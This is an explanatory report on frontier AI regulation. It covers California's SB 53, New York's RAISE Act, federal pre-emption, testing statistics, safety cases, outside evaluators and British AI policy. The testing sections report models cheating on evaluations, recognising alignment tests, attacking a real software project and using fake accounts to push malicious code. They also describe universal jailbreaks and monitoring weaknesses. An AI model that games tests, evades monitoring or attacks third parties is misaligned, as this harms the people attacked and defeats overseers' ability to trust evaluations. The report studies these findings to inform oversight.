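After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compared four ways to decide which developers a law should cover. A threshold can depend on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (including computing power), the model's performance in tests, or its impact (such as its number of users).

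Computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text used in training. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts it just over California's threshold. The company that owns the data centre may also be able to check the figure. This matters because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, an earlier New York law on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many concluded that it did not.

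But suppose a rival gets the same abilities from half as much computing power. Its model needs only 6 × 10²⁵ operations and falls below the threshold, although it is just as dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues expect such improvements to force frequent updates. They add that a count of training operations leaves out the computing power used to answer questions, which developers increasingly rely on, and how widely people use the model.

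Bommasani and colleagues concluded that if legislators use computing power at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny. Test results and real-world impact fit the purpose of a safety law better, but a developer can measure them only after training or release, and experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust. They also advised against using general measures of a developer's size, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation could build an influential model.

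### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Its central definition is "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.

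The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This solves part of the problem of marginal risk, because a developer cannot excuse its model's advice on making a weapon by showing that a rival's chatbot already does the same.

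A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. Legislators thus combined a computing-power threshold with the kind of company-size test that Bommasani and colleagues had advised against. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a very dangerous model must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not need a safety framework and is not subject to the civil penalties.

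A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment and the internal use of its models. Another of the ten is how the company defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The Act sets no thresholds itself and no minimum standard for the company's thresholds.

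Suppose company A promises not to release a model with more than a one in a million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and company B sets its limit at one in a hundred. Each finds that its new model has a one in a thousand chance, and each releases it. Under SB 53, A has broken the law because it broke its promise, while B has complied. The law defines how severe a catastrophe must be, but its only limit on likelihood is that the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it does not forbid developers from creating such a risk. In its findings, the legislature hopes that developers will take "due care", which SB 1047 would have required.

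The Act could therefore encourage companies to make lenient or vague promises, although its disclosure rules create some pressure against this. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If both companies state their limits as numbers, journalists and legislators can at least see that B's limit is 10,000 times looser than A's.

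Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. The theft of a frontier model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time the report may be of little use. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

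The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records late amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million. The committee also analysed an earlier draft that set the threshold at 100 victims and would have required annual independent audits from 2030. The final Act lowered the threshold but dropped the audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

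Without audits, the state has trouble finding out whether a company has followed its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Act protects whistleblowers who work on safety incidents, and their reports may be the state's most useful evidence.

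### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban and copied California's main definitions. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

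| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, first version | RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Single incident only | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Same as SB 53 |
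| Ban on release | If the risk is unreasonable | None | If the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

(The first version of the RAISE Act and SB 1047 also covered some models derived from larger ones.)

The amended RAISE Act is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York is also creating an office, funded by the large developers, within its Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules and demand further information, but it will probably struggle to set a limit on risk because it only has the power to implement the Act, which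 contains no such limit.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Many small harms or one large one

The words "single incident" make a large difference. Suppose an AI agent, acting without meaningful human oversight, breaks into 4,000 small businesses over a year and steals $500,000 from each, for a total of $2 billion. A second agent steals $1.2 billion in one attack on a payment network.

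SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover the second agent, since its one theft exceeds the $1 billion threshold. They probably don't cover the first, because its largest theft is 0.05% of that threshold, even though its victims lose $800 million more in total than the second agent's. The developer's framework would not have to address the risk of such thefts, and if nobody was hurt, the developer would not normally have to report them.

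SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered both agents. Neither bill limited the harm to a single incident, so a court could have added the 4,000 thefts together and compared the total with the threshold of $500 million in California or $1 billion in New York.

There is a reasonable case for the single-incident rule. Police and courts already deal with ordinary theft, and each victim can try to recover the loss. A popular model, like the telephone, might also contribute to thousands of unrelated crimes in a year, and a law that added them together could treat every widely used model as a catastrophe. But the 4,000 thefts are related, because one AI agent carried them all out, perhaps by using the same software flaw. The Attorney General could argue that they formed one incident. Neither Act defines "incident" for this purpose, so a judge would have to decide.

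A large harm must also involve conduct on SB 53's list to be covered. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people in a year, the law would not cover the deaths, even if they all happened in a single incident, because bad medical advice isn't on the list.

### The first enforcement cases

In September 2026, Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Wiener, who had also introduced SB 53, called this a mistake. The law's definitions leave this gap because an AI system can break into another company's computers without injuring anyone or doing $1 billion in damage.

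The state pursued OpenAI anyway. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He subpoenaed OpenAI the following month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

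Bonta called OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine against conduct that interferes with a community's health or safety. It does not require 50 victims, and SB 53 expressly leaves other laws in force.

If the case reaches judgment, a court may have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to decide. The companies that opposed SB 1047 avoided its duty of reasonable care, which came with listed factors and official guidance, but they can still be sued under a doctrine that is at least as vague and was not written with AI in mind.

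### Congress and the state laws

The companies might prefer a single federal law. Congress can override state laws, and by its own terms, SB 53 will not apply where federal law overrides it. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

In June, House Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained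 the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

A Senate draft went further both in regulating AI companies and in overriding state law. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft would restore the main idea of SB 1047 at the national level and add a power to block models before release.

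On 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They wanted "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also called for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that left states free to set stricter rules. The individual signatories included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

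The Trump administration wants one comprehensive federal law to replace what it regards as a patchwork of state laws, as Wiley noted in April. That conflicts directly with the letter's last demand. The industry argues that binding standards would slow innovation and drive talent elsewhere, as OpenAI did about SB 1047.

A single national rule would have advantages, since developers release the same model in all fifty states and reporting the same incident on two different deadlines adds little safety. But this doesn't show that the companies should write the rule. If Congress blocked the state laws without setting a limit of its own, developers would no longer have a legal duty to keep their published promises.

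By early December 2026, Congress had neither enacted a federal standard nor overridden the state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the state-by-state patchwork to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, though she thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard.

### Who would interpret a federal law

If Congress does pass a law against "unsafe" models, an agency will probably apply it first, but judges may have the last word on what it means. For forty years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, under a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The US Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's view and expertise, but they cannot accept its reading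 merely because the words are unclear. (The decision concerns federal agencies. State courts have their own rules for interpreting laws such as SB 53.)

Suppose an agency blocked a model because it had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the developer sued. If the statute banned "unsafe" models without defining the word, a judge would have to decide whether it covered that level of risk, probably with less technical knowledge than either side. Another court might rule differently in another developer's case.

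Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, and words such as "reasonable" can leave the agency some discretion. A court would then check whether the agency had stayed within its powers and reasoned properly, but would not choose the limit itself. Members of Congress who want an expert agency to decide how much risk is acceptable should therefore write that power into the Act and state which harms and benefits the agency must weigh.

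## 2025 to 2026: what tests and safety cases can prove to a regulator

An agency with clear authority to limit the risk from AI models still has to find out whether a particular model meets the limit. Officials have to translate a limit such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe into something engineers can measure, then decide how much to trust the measurement.

### From a legal definition to a test

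The conversion takes six steps. The regulator names a harm, traces a pathway by which the system could cause it, and picks an indicator, meaning something measurable along that pathway. It then chooses a test for the indicator, sets a pass mark and decides what happens to systems that pass or fail.

The table applies these steps to two systems. One is a hypothetical triage tool, which reads the symptoms, pulse and blood pressure of people arriving at an emergency department and recommends how soon each should see a doctor. The other is a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

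| Step | Hospital triage tool | General-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | A patient dies because treatment came too late | A cyberattack does more than $1 billion in damage |
| Pathway | The tool rates a critically ill patient as able to wait, and the nurse agrees | An attacker uses the model to find and exploit an unknown flaw |
| Indicator | Share of critically ill patients rated too low | Whether the model can do this to many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance |
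| Test | Records of past patients, then a trial in which staff can't see the ratings | Attempts on isolated copies of real software |
| Pass mark | No more than 1% | Success on fewer than a set number of systems |
| Decision | The hospital may use the tool, and nurses may overrule it | A model that fails needs stronger safeguards before release |

The right-hand column simplifies a real case. The harm comes from California's SB 53 and the indicator from OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet that threshold and would need stronger safeguards. Someone still had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected those systems must be.

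The triage indicator is closely tied to harm, because doctors can look at the patients whom the tool underrated and estimate how many would have died. The hacking indicator's link to harm is much less direct, because the damage also depends on who uses the model and how quickly defenders respond. Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into similar stages and found unresolved problems at every stage for frontier models.

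The pass mark is a value judgement in both columns, as it was for the skin cancer app. If a hospital receives 2,000 critically ill patients a year, a 1% limit lets the tool underrate 20 of them.

A developer may also use one process to satisfy several laws. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, "systemic" risks include both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. This avoids duplicate work, but a test of hacking ability covers only part of the EU's broader definition of systemic risk.

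### How many tests it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose the triage tool underrates none of 300 critically ill patients in a test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tool might have been lucky. If it fails at a rate p, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

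(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 tests, the bound is 1%, so the tool barely passes. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Only critically ill patients count towards the total. If they make up 3% of arrivals, the hospital needs the records of 10,000 arrivals for the first test and a million for the second. Any failure raises the number of patients needed. The bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so a tool that underrates two critically ill patients must be tested on about 630 to meet the 1% limit.

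The rule depends on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The tests must be independent. If a developer makes 30,000 questions by rewording 300, and the model treats every version of a question alike, it has really run 300 tests.
- The tests must resemble actual use. Records from a hospital with mostly young patients say little about one with mostly elderly patients.
- The testers must notice failures. If they miss half of them, a clean record supports a bound of only 6/n.
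- The system must stay the same, and the developer can't keep trying until it passes. A tool whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a lucky clean record. If its maker runs ten separate tests and reports the best, the chance is 40%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

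That is the most favourable case. If some deaths occurred, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. Testing against Britain's benchmark of careful and competent drivers would take even more driving than testing against the average driver, because careful drivers kill fewer people. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale. Regulators would need other evidence, such as simulations, and would have to keep learning about the cars' safety after release.

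Software tests are much faster than road tests, so a developer might run 30,000 tests of a chatbot in an afternoon. But the rule of three assumes that failures are random, while people trying to misuse a model look for wording that works and can share it. A model that refuses 30,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests may still comply every time with one cleverly worded request.

Testers also measure how much effort it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. According to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A regulator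 could require safeguards to withstand a minimum number of hours of expert attack. Passing that test would show how hard the safeguards are to defeat, but not how often someone will defeat them.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the triage tool's makers count patients as "critically ill" if nurses sent them straight to a doctor. If the nurses tended to overlook heart attacks in women, a tool that copied their decisions would still get an excellent score. The test would measure agreement with the nurses, even if it were run on a million patients.

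Many tests of language models have problems of this kind. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half were meant to measure something with a vague or contested definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Some mixed several abilities. For example, if a logic puzzle also requires the answer in a strict format, a model can solve the puzzle and still lose the mark.

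Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. This would matter a great deal if a law relied on the scores. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A legal pass mark of 91% would fail a model with that score and pass one that scored 92%, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues reviewed research benchmarks, and a regulator could commission better ones. But even a carefully built test can mislead if the model cheats. AISI described a cyber evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests but treats the count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some attempts.

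Another weakness of dangerous-capability tests is that they show a model has at least a certain level of ability, when a safety regulator usually needs to know the most it can do. In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR would have needed to write harder tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

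A capability threshold in a statute could therefore become untestable once models are too good for the available tasks. A regulator would then have to rely on expert judgement or pay for harder tests, probably at short notice.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators of advanced models worry that a model may behave more carefully when it recognises a test, as learner drivers do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concluded that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

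A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, just as a shop assistant can suspect that every customer is a mystery shopper and be equally polite to all of them. The 96% therefore does not mean that the model misbehaves whenever it feels unobserved. The important question is how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, and there is less evidence on that.

Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic's investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. The criticism is fair because a regulator can't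 correct a score without knowing both.

If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour at about 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 provide direct evidence of how it behaves without that suspicion, and the bound rises to about 7.5%, which is 25 times higher. This is a worst case. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, all 1,000 tests count, and if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use, the tests may represent that use quite well.

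Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

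XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects improved training or awareness of the test. The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, also disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

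This is a serious problem for a pass mark written into law. Suppose an Act allows the release of any model that attempts an unauthorised attack in fewer than 0.1% of official tests. If each generation of models gets better at recognising those tests, the same score will be weaker evidence of safety each year. The regulator will still have to accept it until Parliament or Congress amends the Act, even if specialists already know it is unreliable.

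A safer law would define the limit by how the model behaves in use and let the regulator choose and change the tests. The regulator could block a release because of a failed test alone, but would treat a pass as only part of the evidence. Developers would lose some certainty, because the regulator could still refuse a model that passed every published test. It would have to give developers its reasons, and they should be able to challenge them.

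Testing is easier for the hospital because a simple triage classifier can't distinguish a past patient's symptoms from those of someone in the waiting room. But if the manufacturer builds the tool on a general-purpose model, the hospital may also have to deal with a system that can tell tests from real use.

### Safety cases

Since no single score is enough, a regulator can ask the developer for a safety case, which is an explanation of why the evidence as a whole shows that the system is safe enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it later spread to other dangerous industries.

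A safety case begins with a claim about a particular use. For the triage tool, the claim might be that the tool is acceptably safe for sorting adult patients at one hospital, provided a nurse checks every rating. This claim rests on three smaller ones: the tool rarely underrates critically ill patients, nurses notice most of the remaining mistakes, and staff can carry on if the software stops working. The evidence might be test results for the first, a trial on the ward for the second, and a practice shutdown for the third.

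A reviewer then tries to defeat the argument. They might ask whether the trial took place at three in the morning, when one nurse was looking after 40 people, or whether nurses still overrule the tool after six months of finding it right. If the developer can't answer such a question from the evidence, it has to gather more, change the tool or narrow the claim. The case could fail even if the test score is accurate, because the nurses have stopped checking the tool.

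Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies a similar structure to general-purpose models. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may find real mistakes, but Claude is hardly an independent critic.

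Specialists in older kinds of safety engineering are dissatisfied with AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases while leaving out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers controlled hazards throughout its design, manufacture and maintenance, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. For AI models, the argument is too often that the developer tested the finished model and found no problems.

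Feakins and colleagues also found faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. They object to a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit one system in one setting and change as people learn more. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company produces a document to justify a decision it has already made.

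A safety case could already cover the choices developers make during training that affect safety, such as how to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. Feakins and colleagues point to these choices in response to the objection that AI is too new for the old methods. According to that objection, nobody can inspect a model's design for hazards as an engineer inspects a turbine, so tests of the finished model have to provide more of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is young, and they acknowledge that some of the researchers they criticise briefly discuss earlier stages of development.

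The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more radical objection. He thinks that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and that writing a safety case makes people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of the method at its best, but Greenblatt's worry also applies to established industries.

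A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the independent adviser had failed to check their work properly. A regulator that adopts safety cases for AI will need reviewers with the time and authority to reject them.

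OpenAI has moved towards full safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

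These reviews partly address the complaint that AI safety cases start too late. But OpenAI still decides whether its own case is convincing, and no one outside the company can reject it the way the nuclear regulator can reject an operator's case.

### Who checks the developer's evidence?

The developer has to do some of the checking because it knows its model best, but it also wants to release the model. A paid auditor is somewhat more independent, but if the developer can choose a different auditor next year, a strict one may lose the contract. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI has supported two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

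A public institute such as AISI doesn't need the developer's fees. It can compare models from several companies and publish what it finds. But AISI is not a regulator, and its trends report was not intended to make policy recommendations, according to the announcement of the report. AISI can tell ministers that a safeguard failed, but someone else has to decide whether to stop the release.

Outsiders gained much better access to developers in autumn 2026, though on the companies' terms. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it called employee-like access. The conditions of METR's work at the company varied:

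| METR's work | What METR could examine | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the misalignment section of the *Risk Report*, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 employees | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
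| Evaluation of Mythos 5.2, 9 November | The model through a developer interface, and some company information | Could review and edit | METR approved the final text |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's review. METR (2026) was not paid for the Mythos 5.2 evaluation. Neither fact suggests that Anthropic bought or dictated a favourable result. But a veto can affect what an evaluator writes before the company reviews it, and readers would never see a review that the company had blocked.

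The November assessment was the most thorough of the three. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, without unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The public version omits much of the evidence that might help an outsider narrow that range.

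Anthropic's stated purpose, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable on safety as well as commercial grounds. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

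That trust matters most when the evaluator and the company disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a legal duty had depended on that threshold, someone would have had to settle the disagreement, and under a voluntary arrangement that person would have worked for Anthropic.

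OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) and sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It is sensible to settle these matters in advance, but OpenAI wrote the protocols for its own assessment.

Such arrangements have already limited what British politicians can learn. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to give the committee the full METR report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

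A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could check METR's work without revealing Anthropic's secrets to competitors, but it would need enough specialists to do so. METR's team took 11 weeks to study one question at one company, and a regulator would have to study more than one question at each of several companies.

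## 2023 to December 2026: Britain moves from regulators' principles towards an AI bill

No British regulator has a legal right to see the evidence that Anthropic declined to give MPs. The Conservative Government's March 2023 white paper on AI set out five principles and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It did not propose a new regulator. The first principle was "safety, security and robustness", and the others covered transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions.

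The white paper explained the first principle by saying that AI should work in a robust, secure and safe way throughout its life, and that those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks. This uses the word "safe" to define safety, so regulators had to work out what the principle meant in practice. The Health and Safety Executive would do this for warehouse robots, the medicines regulator for diagnostic tools, and the Financial Conduct Authority for software that approves loans.

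Relying on existing regulators has an advantage for deployed systems. An inspector who has spent years in hospitals can probably judge a triage tool better than a general AI official could. The approach works much less well for general-purpose models. If a chatbot gives one user bad advice about her heart pills, misleads another about his pension and tells a third how to disable a burglar alarm, two regulators and the police might each look at one incident, but none would be responsible for examining the model.

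The principles also had no legal force. The Government expected to make regulators take account of them later, but lost office in 2024 without doing so. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. The article reported on a February 2026 hearing where regulators warned that new powers alone would not be enough to deal with AI's ethical harms.

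### Bills that never became law

Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, tried to put the principles into law. His private member's bill (one that does not come from the Government) passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He introduced it again in March 2025. Clause 1 would have created an AI Authority. According to his *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025), the Authority would have monitored how well the whole regulatory framework worked and how the principles were being put into practice.

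The bill defined AI, but not "safe". It would have required businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an officer to ensure that they used it safely, so a company employee would have been the first to interpret the word. The Authority could have noticed if officers at different companies interpreted it differently. On 4 June 2026, a peer was still asking ministers to put the principles on a statutory footing, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that publishes debates.

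Labour promised rules that would cover fewer companies but could have been stricter. Its manifesto committed to regulating developers of the most powerful models, and Rough notes that the 2024 King's Speech included a similar commitment. That November Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. His plan would have secured evidence about a model, but someone would still have had to decide how much risk would make the model unacceptable.

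No bill followed. In February 2025, the Government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023, the official definition of AI safety had covered psychological and economic harm. Ministers were entitled to set priorities for a small research body, but they had also narrowed the working meaning of AI safety in Whitehall without a vote in Parliament.

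### The power in section 248

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harms from illegal AI-generated content. Rough reported that ministers had not used this power by mid-October 2026.

Illegal content is a fairly easy place to start because legislators have already decided what counts as harm, as with the EU's ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of children. The remaining arguments are mostly about safeguards.

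The same power seems poorly suited to the risks in Labour's manifesto. A model that helps design a virus might produce text that is legal to publish, and a model that breaks out of a test may not produce any content. Ministers could try to read "AI safety" broadly, but a developer facing an expensive order would have good reason to ask a court whether Parliament meant the power to extend that far.

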